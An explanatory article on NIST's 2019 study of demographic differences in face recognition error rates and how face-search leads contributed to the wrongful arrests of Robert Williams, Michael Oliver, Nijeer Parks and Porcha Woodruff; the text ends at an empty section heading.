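# The 2019 NIST study of demographic effects in face recognition, and the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams, Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Porcha Woodruff

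## How face searches work and how their errors are counted

In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which measured how the error rates of 189 face recognition algorithms vary with sex, age, race and country of birth. Between 2019 and 2023 police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested four innocent Black people, Robert Williams, Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Porcha Woodruff, after face searches returned their photographs. How far the study explains the arrests depends on what kind of search the police ran and which errors NIST counted.

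### From photograph to score

A face search starts from a probe, the photograph of the person someone wants to identify. The probe is a posed portrait at a passport office, but in a theft investigation it is often a surveillance camera frame, which gives the algorithm less information. A detector finds the face, crops it and shrinks it to the algorithm's input size, typically between 112 × 112 and 256 × 256 pixels according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Shrinking the image this much removes skin pores and individual hairs, and often the small scars and moles that a human examiner would use to tell two similar people apart.

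A neural network then converts the small image into a feature vector, a list of numbers. Developers train the network on photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, so that two photographs produce similar lists if they show the same person and different lists if they do not. The trained network has a general method for extracting whatever in a face tends to stay the same when lighting, pose or expression changes, not a record of particular people. It has usually never processed a photograph of the person in the probe.

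The last component compares two feature vectors and produces a similarity score. It cannot require an exact match, because no two photographs of a face are identical. Each developer chooses the scale of the score. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by the NIST study's lead author, gives scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken some years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair 6803.72 and another 0.4118, and both scores are strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 gave 2521, which is a failed match. Interpreting a score requires knowing how often that algorithm gives a score at least as high to photographs of two different people. The score is not the probability that the photographs show the same person.

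### Three uses of the score

Verification, or one-to-one comparison, is the simplest use of face recognition. A phone or a passport gate compares a live photograph with a stored one and accepts the person if the similarity score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner.

Identification, or one-to-many search, compares the probe with a gallery of many people. The British National Physical Laboratory (NPL) explains in an October 2025 report that the operator sets the maximum number of candidates the search may return and the threshold, which is the minimum score a candidate needs to be included. A casino looking for banned gamblers wants a high threshold because nearly everyone who walks in is absent from its gallery, so nearly every search should return no candidates.

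Police looking for a lead usually run an investigative search, in which the threshold is zero and the algorithm returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, ranked by score for a person to review. The list in the Williams case had 243 candidates, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026).

Grother's slides show both kinds of search on one set of scores. Eight candidates score 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. A search with a threshold of 3.0 returns only the top candidate, while an investigative search, which has no threshold, returns all eight. If the top candidate had never been in the gallery, the threshold search would correctly return nobody, but the investigative search would move everyone else up a place, putting the candidate with 2.998 at rank one. Someone in any gallery has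 to be the most similar to the probe, even if the offender isn't there. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) notes that every name a one-to-many search returns is wrong if the offender is not in the gallery.

The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023, searching 12 million mugshots, found the correct entry 99.9 percent of the time. That figure counts only searches for people who were in the gallery, using photographs taken under mostly ideal conditions. Headline figures like this one do not cover an investigator's search for a stranger in a surveillance image, because the stranger may not be in the gallery and the image was not taken under those conditions.

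Without a threshold to filter out weak matches, the reviewer has to reject the wrong candidates, even if that means rejecting everyone on the list. People are not very good at this. Argueta and colleagues review an experiment in which professional examiners, shown the eight passport photographs that an older algorithm ranked closest to a probe, got about 70% right. They also cite work in which longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer hits, and other work in which a better algorithm made the examiner's job harder because its wrong candidates were more convincing.

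### Counting the errors

Every error is either a false negative or a false positive, and each type has one rate for comparisons and another for searches. T stands for the threshold.

A false negative in verification is a failure to match two photographs of the same person:

False negative rate (verification) = same-person comparisons scoring below T / all same-person comparisons

In a search it is a failure to find someone who is in the gallery, either because the score is too low or because the right photograph sits further down the list than the reviewer looks. If the reviewer looks at the top R candidates:

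False negative rate (search) = searches for enrolled people whose photograph scores below T or ranks below R / all searches for enrolled people

The false match rate (FMR) belongs to verification. It is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match:

FMR = different-person comparisons scoring at or above T / all different-person comparisons

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) belongs to searches, and specifically to searches for people who are not in the gallery:

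FPIR = searches for absent people that return at least one candidate at or above T / all searches for absent people

An investigative search sets the threshold at zero, so it always returns candidates and its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% by definition. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences between groups in an algorithm's false positive rate are "immaterial" in these searches, because the algorithm returns 50 candidates regardless. The number of candidates is the same for every group, but how closely they resemble the probe photo may still differ.

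Where there is a threshold, the FMR and the FPIR are connected, because one search of a gallery of N people amounts to N comparisons. Grother and colleagues give the first-order relation:

FMR = FPIR / N

If an operator searches a gallery of 1,000,000 faces and accepts a false match in one of every 100 searches for people who aren't in it, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 0.01. The false match rate (FMR) for each comparison then has to be 0.01 / 1,000,000, or one in a hundred million. Access control systems are typically set to an FMR between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Even at one in a hundred thousand, each search of this gallery would produce about ten false matches.

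The relation is an approximation, good while the FPIR is small. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them gives a false match is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times, and so:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of 10⁻⁸, this is just under 1%, as before. At ten times that FMR, 10⁻⁷, it is about 9.5%. (The simple relation gives 10% because it counts a search with two false matches twice.) At a hundred times, 10⁻⁶, it is 63%. Two groups can therefore both have FMRs that look negligible, while one group gets a false alarm in one of every hundred searches and the other in one of every ten.

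The formula assumes that the comparisons in a search are independent, which is not quite true, because they all share the same probe and galleries contain siblings and twins. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, tested the formula on a set of about 13,000 people and found that it somewhat overestimated the FPIR but predicted the ratio between groups very closely. NIST also tested a few algorithms that depart from the formula by design, so that their FPIR hardly changes with the size of the gallery.

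### Who else is in the gallery

The formula also treats everyone in the gallery as equally likely to be mistaken for the person in the probe, although people of the same demographic group are more likely to be. Grother and colleagues cite an earlier Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm, in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race gave an FMR a hundred times higher than pairing them at random.

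Drozdowski and colleagues therefore split the gallery in two. For a probe from group x, in a gallery with Nₓ people from that group and Nᵧ from another:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR within x)^Nₓ × (1 − FMR between x and y)^Nᵧ

The earlier example, with an FMR of 10⁻⁷ and an FPIR of 9.5%, assumed that all 1,000,000 people in the gallery resembled the probe's group. If only 500,000 do, and the other half come from a group that never produces a false match with the probe, the FPIR falls to 4.9%. If the other half produces false matches at a tenth of the rate, which is roughly the gap the same researchers measured between comparisons within one sex and comparisons across the sexes, the FPIR is 5.4%. The error rate nearly halves in both cases, although the algorithm, the threshold and the total size of the gallery stay the same.

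The makeup of the gallery can cancel or reverse a difference in FMR between groups. Suppose one group has an FMR of 10⁻⁷ and 100,000 people in the gallery, and another has an FMR of 10⁻⁸ and 900,000 people. If we ignore false matches between people from different groups, the FPIRs are 1.0% and 0.9%, so the tenfold difference in FMR almost disappears. In experiments by Drozdowski and colleagues, the FMR was almost four times higher among women than among men. Women also had the higher FPIR when the gallery was balanced. When men made up 75% of the gallery, the two FPIRs were nearly identical, and when they made up 90%, the men's was higher. Predicting which group will suffer more false matches in a particular police database therefore requires knowing who is in the database, as well as the FMRs measured on pairs of photographs.

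FPIR is not a useful measure for investigative searches, but gallery size affects them too, because a larger gallery can contain closer lookalikes. Argueta and colleagues searched for Black men in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots of Black men, after removing every photograph of the man in the probe. They put the top-ranked wrong man from each gallery into a six-photograph lineup with the same five fillers. Volunteers who had studied photographs of the real target picked the wrong man more often, and with more confidence, when he came from a larger gallery. The experiment used only eight target faces, all from one group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is expected, because a search that covers more people from the target's demographic group is more likely to find a close lookalike.

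*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports that blurring the probe, or reducing the resolution of the face in it, can significantly increase the FPIR.

### One threshold for everyone

Nearly all working systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, so a fair comparison between groups has to do the same. Grother and colleagues give an example in which an operator sets the threshold so that one in 5,000 comparisons between different people in group X gives a false match. At the same threshold, the rate in group Y is one in 1,000. A researcher who adjusts the threshold separately for each group until both rates reach one in 5,000 will report no difference in false match rate, even though the rate for Y would be five times as high in actual use. The false negative rate reported for Y will also be for a threshold that nobody uses.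 Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies adjust thresholds in this way.

The operator could raise the threshold for everyone until Y's false positive rate also falls to one in 5,000, but this would produce more false negatives in both groups.

The example also shows why a single figure for "accuracy" is of little use. If an algorithm tends to give one group higher scores, both when two photos show the same person and when they don't, a fixed threshold will produce more false matches and fewer false negatives in that group. Before the NIST study appeared, researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology had found this pattern for African Americans compared with white people. Someone who looked only at false negatives would have concluded that the algorithms favoured African Americans.

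### Recognition and gender classification

Much of the argument about biased face recognition in the years before the NIST study rested on research into a different kind of software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study led from the MIT Media Lab, tested commercial programs that classify the person in a single photograph as a man or a woman. The programs did poorly on Black women, and people widely cited the result as evidence about face recognition. NIST did not test how well algorithms classify faces, but on the day it published its study, Privacy SOS's *New federal government study confirms face surveillance isn’t ready for primetime* reported that NIST had found algorithms still having "trouble properly classifying the faces of darker-skinned women", as *Gender Shades* had.

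A classifier puts one image in a category its developer chose in advance, while a recognition algorithm measures how alike two images are. A program could get a woman's sex wrong in every photograph and still match those photographs to each other perfectly. It could also get everyone's sex right and still confuse two women. A gender classifier's error rate therefore can't be used to work out an FMR or a false negative rate. Grother and colleagues took two warnings from the MIT work, that group membership can matter a good deal to software that processes faces and that developers differ widely, and they ran their own study to measure the analogous effects in recognition. NIST now runs its tests of recognition and of face analysis as separate programmes.

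The other prompt was *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 report on police use of face recognition from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school. The law school's press release, *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (2016), said that more than 117 million American adults were in a law enforcement face recognition network and that one in four agencies could access the technology, with almost no regulation. The report had little research on race to draw on. Its chapter *Racial Bias* relied mainly on a study co-written by an FBI expert, in which several leading algorithms performed worse on African Americans, women and young adults. Two major face recognition companies told the Georgetown researchers that they did not test for racial bias, and one police department in Washington state said that its system "does not see race".

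The chapter also pointed out that police arrest African Americans disproportionately, which probably leaves them overrepresented in mugshot databases. That alone would produce more false matches for a Black person's probe, because the search would compare it with more Black faces, even if the algorithm's FMR were the same for every group.

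## What the NIST study measured and found

Developers send NIST finished software, and the agency tests it without retraining or adjusting it. For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers, mostly companies but also a few universities. Some of the algorithms were prototypes not yet for sale.

The study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from four US government collections. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, names the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI as the suppliers. One collection held mugshots from routine police bookings between 2002 and 2017. The others held photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the United States. The pictures taken at the border are of the lowest quality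 because officers have little time and little control over the setting.

Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, NIST used country of birth as a rough proxy for race and included only 24 countries with fairly low levels of long-distance immigration. Its results for West African faces are therefore for people born in Ghana, Liberia or Nigeria, while those for Black faces are for people labeled Black in American police records.

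### Thresholds and pairs

The false match results come from the 126 verification algorithms in the study. In the largest test, each algorithm compared 442,019 application photographs with 441,517 photographs of other people, making 195 billion comparisons. NIST used mugshots to set each algorithm's threshold for this test, choosing the lowest one that kept the false match rate at or below three in 100,000 over 93 million comparisons between different people.

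In a separate test on mugshots, each algorithm made 3 million comparisons for each of eight groups, defined by two sexes and four races. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that white men had a false match rate of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The other groups' results can be read as multiples of that rate.

Testers have traditionally paired people at random. This makes the FMR look low, because a random pair might be an elderly Polish man and a young Vietnamese woman, whom hardly any algorithm would confuse. Someone travelling on a stolen passport would pick one belonging to a person of the same sex and about the same age and origin. When NIST paired people this way, the FMR rose more than tenfold within each country. Grother and colleagues think testers took random pairing from fingerprint work, where they believed genes had little influence on the features being compared.

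### False positives

False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. One of the more accurate algorithms, from Imperial College London, had a false match rate of 0.000046 for pairs of Polish people of the same sex and 0.0024 for pairs of Vietnamese people of the same sex, about fifty times as high. For most algorithms, rates were highest among people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest among Eastern Europeans.

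For almost all algorithms, the false match rate was highest among Somalis. Grother and colleagues suspected mislabelled photographs, since two pictures of one man filed under two names would look like a false match. They rejected this explanation because the rate was also high between Somalis and Ethiopians, and one person's photographs are unlikely to be filed under two nationalities. Most of the Somali women wore headdresses that left only the face visible, but rates were also high among the men, who almost never wore them.

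In comparisons of people of the same sex, false match rates among East Africans were often about 100 times those among Eastern Europeans. In other cases, sex and origin together produced a gap of that size. For one cluster of algorithms, the false match rate was about 0.00012 among Eastern European women, four times the target of 0.00003, which many algorithms met among Eastern European men. Among West African women it was about 0.003, which is 25 times the rate among Eastern European women and 100 times the target. Women generally had two to five times as many false positives as men. Rates were also highest among the oldest adults and the youngest children. When the Imperial College algorithm compared visa photographs of children aged four or under, of the same sex and from the same region, about one comparison in 40 gave a false match, at a threshold that gave one in 10,000 overall.

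The mugshot test is the closest to American policing. The Imperial College algorithm gave these results for pairs of the same sex and race:

| Group | FMR | Multiple of the rate for white men |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian women | 0.0068 | 68 |
| American Indian men | 0.0047 | 47 |
| Black women, Asian women | about 0.001 | about 10 |
| Black men | about 0.00025 | about 2.5 |
| White men | 0.0001 | 1 |

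Williams, Oliver and Parks are Black men, and the rate for Black men is much closer to the rate for white men than the study's best-known figures suggest. Grother and colleagues do not discuss the rate for Black men in their text. The value in the table is approximate because it comes from a chart that rounds logarithms to one decimal place. The same chart gives about 0.00016, or 1.6 times the white men's rate, for an algorithm from the Chinese company Yitu. Two algorithms are weak evidence about the other 124. An earlier study at the Florida Institute of Technology, which used mugshots of about 10,000 African Americans and 2,800 white people, had found a roughly tenfold difference in false positives. However, two of its four algorithms were too inaccurate to represent commercial products.

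### Clues about the causes

NIST did not try to explain the differences, and did not relate errors to skin tone. But several algorithms developed in China, including those from Yitu, Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua, had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. High rates for East Asians are therefore avoidable, and the most likely cause is the choice of faces a developer trains on. Yitu said in 2017 that its training data included around a billion photographs of Chinese nationals.

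The developer's location does not fully explain these differences, however. Algorithms from SenseTime and Deepglint, also Chinese, had the usual high rates across East Asia, and the few algorithms from developers in India and Bangladesh did no better than others on South Asian faces. Grother and colleagues describe Yitu's rates for West Africans as near the target too, but their chart puts the rate for Ghanaian men at about six times the target. That is still much lower than the Imperial College algorithm's rate of twenty times the target.

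On *FRTE Demographics*, its page of ongoing results, NIST now gives two reasons for false positives. The main one is that some faces are anatomically similar, which a better photograph will not change. The other is that an algorithm can give one group higher scores overall if its training data included too few people from that group. Both reasons can apply at once, because an algorithm trained on few faces of one kind may not have learned the features that tell those faces apart.

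### False negatives

False negative rates varied much less between demographic groups than false positive rates did, usually by a factor below three. The best algorithms failed to match fewer than 0.5% of same-person mugshot pairs, even at a strict threshold. The choice of algorithm affected false negative rates more than the demographic group did, since they ranged from below 0.5% to above 10% across algorithms.

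In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rate, while Asian and American Indian people had the highest. Race may not be the reason, because faces change with age and the groups may have differed in the time between a person's two photographs. Grother and colleagues had not yet analysed that gap. In comparisons with the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates instead, especially if they were older. The researchers inspected the pictures and found that bright light behind the traveller often left dark-skinned faces underexposed. Better lighting would therefore reduce this difference, but the false positive differences appeared even in well-lit portraits.

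### Searches of a gallery

No earlier study had measured demographic effects in one-to-many searches. In its news release, NIST reported higher false positive rates for African American women in these searches, which used an FBI set of 1.6 million mugshots. An annex, NIST (2019), breaks down the search errors for balanced sets of people aged 20 to 40, such as sets of Black and white men or of Black women and Black men.

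Differences that appeared in verification usually appeared in searches too, but six developers (Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks) supplied search algorithms with stable false positive rates across groups. For some of these, NIST could detect no difference between groups. Grother and colleagues point out that a search algorithm, unlike a one-to-one algorithm, has a gallery to draw on. It could, for instance, check whether a high score stands out from everyone else's. NEC's algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate NIST had ever tested, so treating groups equally did not require giving up accuracy.

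### What the study left out

NIST used no photographs from surveillance video or the internet. A critic had already complained that the agency's tests on standard portraits did not translate to everyday conditions. Grother and colleagues correctly replied that false positive differences appeared even in good portraits, but this does not show how large the differences are when the probe image is a poor frame from a shop camera.

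NIST also did not test human reviewers. This is a large gap for police work, because NIST considered false positive differences immaterial in searches without a threshold on the grounds that a person makes the decision. It cites evidence that people vary widely in their ability to compare faces, that many do it badly, and that performance depends on the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person in the photograph. A second annex (NIST, 2019) gives the similarity scores of the candidates by rank, sex and race.

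NIST also declined to average its results across algorithms because it said such a figure would be as uninformative as the average temperature of Montreal and Miami. A police department uses one algorithm, so readers can use the study to help judge that department only if they know which algorithm it uses.

### The dispute over the headline

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist. It stressed that the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups, and that the most accurate verification algorithms had low error rates for most groups. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, said that only four of 116 algorithms had an FMR above 1% for any group in the mugshot test.

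ITIF's statement about search algorithms agrees with the study if it refers to the few developers NIST named. Whether its statement about verification is accurate depends on what counts as low. The Imperial College algorithm was among the more accurate, yet its FMR differed fiftyfold between Polish and Vietnamese faces. An FMR of 0.0024 may be tolerable for unlocking a phone, which few strangers try to do, but a search of 10,000 people from the same group would produce about 24 false matches at that rate.

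The trade body's 1% limit is very lenient. White men had an FMR of 0.01% in that test, so an algorithm could produce false matches a hundred times as often for another group and still pass. The Imperial College algorithm passes with an FMR of 0.68% for American Indian women.

In a second piece, *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the association quotes NIST as calling error rates "absolutely low" and demographic differences "much smaller". Grother and colleagues used both phrases about false negatives, and by "much smaller" they meant smaller than the differences in the gender classifiers in the MIT research. They concluded that demographic differences in false positives, the error that can lead to a wrongful accusation, were large and widespread, so the quotations do not support the association's case on that error.

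Critics of the technology have mostly answered with examples of its use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose staff confronted customers and banned some from its stores after bad matches. Federal regulators barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, and noted more false positives in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Comparing stores cannot show how much of the difference the algorithm caused, but the case illustrates why the performance of the best algorithms does little to protect people who encounter a different one, or a good one that a company uses badly. Grother and colleagues hold the owner of a system responsible for knowing its algorithm, preferably by testing it on the owner's own photographs.

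### Measurements since 2019

In 2019 NIST acknowledged that its evaluations had mainly rewarded developers for reducing false negatives, and it planned to publish figures to push them towards equal false positive rates across demographic groups. For each verification algorithm, NIST now lists the best and worst false match rates among 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex.

It does the same for searches, with eight groups defined by sex and region of birth. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a gallery of about 350,000 people and probes showing about 654,000 people. For one algorithm, the FPIR was about 200 times higher for East Asian women, and about 19 times higher for West African women, than for Eastern European women. For another, the FPIR stayed within three times the rate for Eastern European women.

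NIST warns that these figures depend partly on who is in the gallery, and the effect is considerable. The gallery holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If we ignore false matches between groups and divide each false positive identification rate by the number of people in the group, the first algorithm's false match rate is about 60 times higher for East Asian women and about 50 times higher for West African women than for Eastern European women. The algorithm is therefore almost as bad at telling West African women apart as it is at telling East Asian women apart, although East Asian women have ten times as many false alarms.

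Differences by sex also persist in some newer algorithms. In 2022, Grother presented results for an algorithm at a threshold that produced one false alarm per 1,000 searches for men aged 30 to 45. For women of the same age, it produced nearly nine per 1,000. Accuracy has improved broadly since the study, and Grother's 2026 slides list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

British police provided an example. They search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, about 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm behind these searches, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive identification rates:

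| Group | FPIR |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At this setting, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database wrongly returned someone, compared with one in 2,500 searches for a white person who was not in it. The rate for Black men was ten times the rate for white people but far below the rate for Black women, a pattern similar to the one in NIST's mugshot test. These were investigative searches by police, but they used a threshold, so NIST's argument that differences in false positives are immaterial does not apply.

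According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the figures come from a lower threshold setting, and a higher one would have produced fewer false positives. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

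The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. Its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests for a new national matching service names the supplier as Idemia, one of the developers whose search algorithms had shown no detectable false positive difference in 2019.

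## How false matches led to four arrests

On October 2, 2018, a man in a St. Louis Cardinals cap spent two minutes in a Shinola shop in Detroit and stole five watches. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams in his driveway for the theft. His lawsuit produced an unusually full record of the investigation, including sworn testimony from the examiner who ran the face search. Some of the account comes only from Williams's side, in the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a University of Michigan law clinic filed for him. No jury tested its allegations, because Detroit settled.

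### The search for a watch thief

The shop's cameras filmed the thief from above and at a distance, with the brim of his cap shading his face. According to the complaint, a salesperson had talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds, but Detroit police did nothing with the case for five months. On March 8, 2019, they sent three stills to the Michigan State Police and asked for a face recognition search.

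Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner there, chose one still and cropped other people out of it. In *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, King (2023), a biometrics researcher paid by Williams's lawyers to review the search, estimated that the thief's face measured about 43 × 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that some algorithms can cope with 35 pixels between the eyes if the photograph is otherwise nearly perfect. In the NIST image sets he lists for comparison, the average distance between the eyes ranges from 38 pixels for webcam pictures to 113 for mugshots. When a face is as small as the thief's, the software has to enlarge the image by estimating the missing pixels from their neighbours. Scores for two photographs of the same person then fall towards the scores for different people, and the ranking becomes less informative about who is in the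 picture.

The state's database held about 49 million images, including current and expired driver's licence photographs, mugshots and prison photographs. Two algorithms searched it, one from Rank One Computing from about 2018 and an older one from NEC from about 2011. NEC also supplied the most accurate search algorithm in NIST's 2019 study, but Michigan's NEC algorithm was years older. King thinks it probably predated the use of neural networks and could not have handled this picture with any accuracy.

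The Rank One and NEC algorithms each returned 243 candidates, the fixed number for that system. An FBI system that Coulson searched at the same time returned none. In *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), she testified that Williams came ninth on the Rank One list and did not appear on the NEC list. The photograph in ninth place came from an expired licence. His current licence photograph was in the same database, but neither algorithm returned it, which King considers an obvious sign that the match was doubtful. Coulson did not ask why the FBI system had returned no candidates, and did not act on his absence from the NEC list. No procedure required her to check his other photographs.

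Coulson usually compared about 25 candidates if the probe was sharp and up to 150 if it was poor. A longer list helps to find an offender who ranks low because the picture is bad, but it also gives the examiner more lookalikes to reject when she has less detail to go on. Coulson testified that she had liked the position of Williams's ear tips, among many other features. But in her report she rated the probe "poor" and recorded that the ears were not fully visible and that the cap hid the hairline and eyebrows. She noted obstructions for eight of the 13 features on her form. According to King, an examiner can judge skin tone, sex and general appearance at this resolution, but not the details that distinguish one person from another.

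A second reviewer received the two photographs without the candidate lists and approved the lead within four minutes. The report sent to Detroit included a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not give police probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American law requires for an arrest.

### The lineup and the warrant

Detective Donald Bussa took over the investigation in May 2019. The ACLU complaint says that he tried and failed to show a photo lineup to people who had been in the shop. He turned instead to Katherine Johnston, a loss-prevention contractor who had watched the surveillance video but had not been there. Another detective had already told her that face recognition had produced a match. She compared six photographs with a still from the video while Bussa stood a few feet away, and she picked Williams.

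This procedure did not test anyone's memory of the thief. Johnston repeated Coulson's comparison without Coulson's training. Detectives were not supposed to treat Coulson's opinion as an identification, and King finds it concerning that they relied on Johnston's.

In his warrant request, Bussa called the search result "a hit". The complaint alleges that he did not disclose that Johnston was not an eyewitness, that the matching photograph was out of date, or that police had linked the thief to other shop thefts and to a number plate with no connection to Williams. A magistrate approved the warrant on August 25, 2019. Police had not checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

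Officers arrested Robert Williams on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still of the suspect, he held it beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. They said they had no authority to release him, and he waited about eight more hours. Prosecutors dismissed the charge on January 23 but kept the right to bring it again. In a later statement, which Good Morning America reported, they acknowledged that the dismissal did not make up for his hours in jail. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

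### Why the lineup added so little

A photo lineup usually contains one suspect and five fillers, people the police do not suspect. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, a witness who guesses will pick him one time in six and otherwise pick a filler, which does no harm. A face search removes much of that protection because it selects the suspect from a huge database for his resemblance to the offender, while an officer selects the fillers by hand from far fewer photographs.

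The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), an outside submission in Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit, quotes an expert report that the eyewitness researcher Margaret Bull Kovera wrote for Williams. Kovera thought Williams very probably looked more like the thief than any of the fillers, the people in a lineup who are not suspects. She noted that dissimilar fillers make a mistaken identification more likely.

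As a hypothetical example, suppose police put 100 leads from face searches into lineups, and 10 are right. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, so they pick six of the 10 guilty people. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, they also pick nine of the 90 innocent people, and 40% of the people they pick are guilty. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes and witnesses pick them 40% of the time, they pick 36 of the 90, and only 14% of the people they pick are guilty. That is little better than the 10% of leads that were right before the lineup, so the second lineup adds very little evidence to the search, even though witnesses recognise offenders equally well in both cases.

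In a lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues, people picked the wrong man more often when he came from a larger gallery. Michigan's database was about 2,000 times the size of the largest gallery in the experiment. Detroit's police chief acknowledged in August 2023 that going straight from a search to a lineup could "taint the photo lineup".

### Nijeer Parks and the meaning of a score

In early 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, confronted a suspected shoplifter at a Hampton Inn. He showed them a Tennessee driver's licence that they judged invalid and possibly fake, then nearly hit an officer as he escaped, according to Biometric Update's *NJ man wrongfully arrested based on facial recognition sues police and prosecutors*. A face search using the licence photograph returned Nijeer Parks.

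The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) in Parks's lawsuit says the police declared Parks their suspect 30 minutes after receiving the lead. The only confirmation was an officer's own comparison. The similarity score was 594 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, which a witness in the lawsuit described as "not a very high number". The warrant applications called the result a "high profile comparison", a term the ACLU believes the officers made up. When Parks sued, the defendants wrongly told the court that the software gives the probability of a positive match.

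Police in Florida relied on a similar figure when they arrested Robert Dillon after a search reported a "93 percent match". The chance that such a match shows the right man can be far lower than 93%. Suppose that only one in a million comparisons between different people scores that high. A search of 49 million images would still return about 49 wrong photographs at or above that score. Before anyone considers other evidence, each photograph has a 2% chance of being the offender's if his is among the results, making 50 in total, and no chance if it isn't.

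Woodbridge police had better evidence available. Reisman, a lawyer at the ACLU of New Jersey, lists the suspect's fingerprints on a glass door, a water bottle with his DNA, a receipt in his abandoned rental car and a shoe he lost while running away. Parks did not drive or have a driver's licence, according to The Daily Beast's *New Jersey Man Sues Police*. He spent ten days in jail, and the case against him lasted nearly ten months. He later settled his lawsuit.

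### Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff

On July 31, 2019, the day Bussa sent prosecutors his request for Williams's arrest, Detroit police stopped Michael Oliver, 27, on his way to work. Bussa was also the detective in Oliver's case. Oliver was accused of snatching a phone on May 5, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. The probe was a distorted still from the victim's phone video that showed a dark-skinned man in a red hoodie but did not show his face clearly. A witness then picked Oliver from a lineup of six photographs. Oliver had prominent tattoos on his arms, but no tattoos were visible on the man in the video.

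Oliver spent more than two days in jail. Detroit later argued in his damages suit that a state court had already found probable cause against him in the criminal case. If so, a judge had also missed the mistake at a hearing. Oliver was not convicted. He settled the suit for $110,000, and the federal court closed it in August 2024.

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant and getting her two children ready for school on February 16, 2023, when six Detroit officers arrived with a warrant for robbery and carjacking, Fortune (2023) reported from her lawsuit. The probe image, from a business's security camera, showed a woman in a hat looking to the side. A search of arrest photographs returned 73 candidates, including a 2019 picture of Woodruff. The complaining witness picked that picture from a lineup. According to the ACLU brief, the investigating officer saw that Woodruff was the wrong woman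 as soon as they met, when she was already in custody.

Woodruff spent ten hours in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in March for insufficient evidence. She is the only one of the four whose damages claim failed. Judge Judith Levy dismissed the suit on August 5, 2025 (SAN, *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*), although she called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). According to AFRO's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, the judge ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not proved that police lacked probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal.

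### Did the differences NIST measured cause the arrests?

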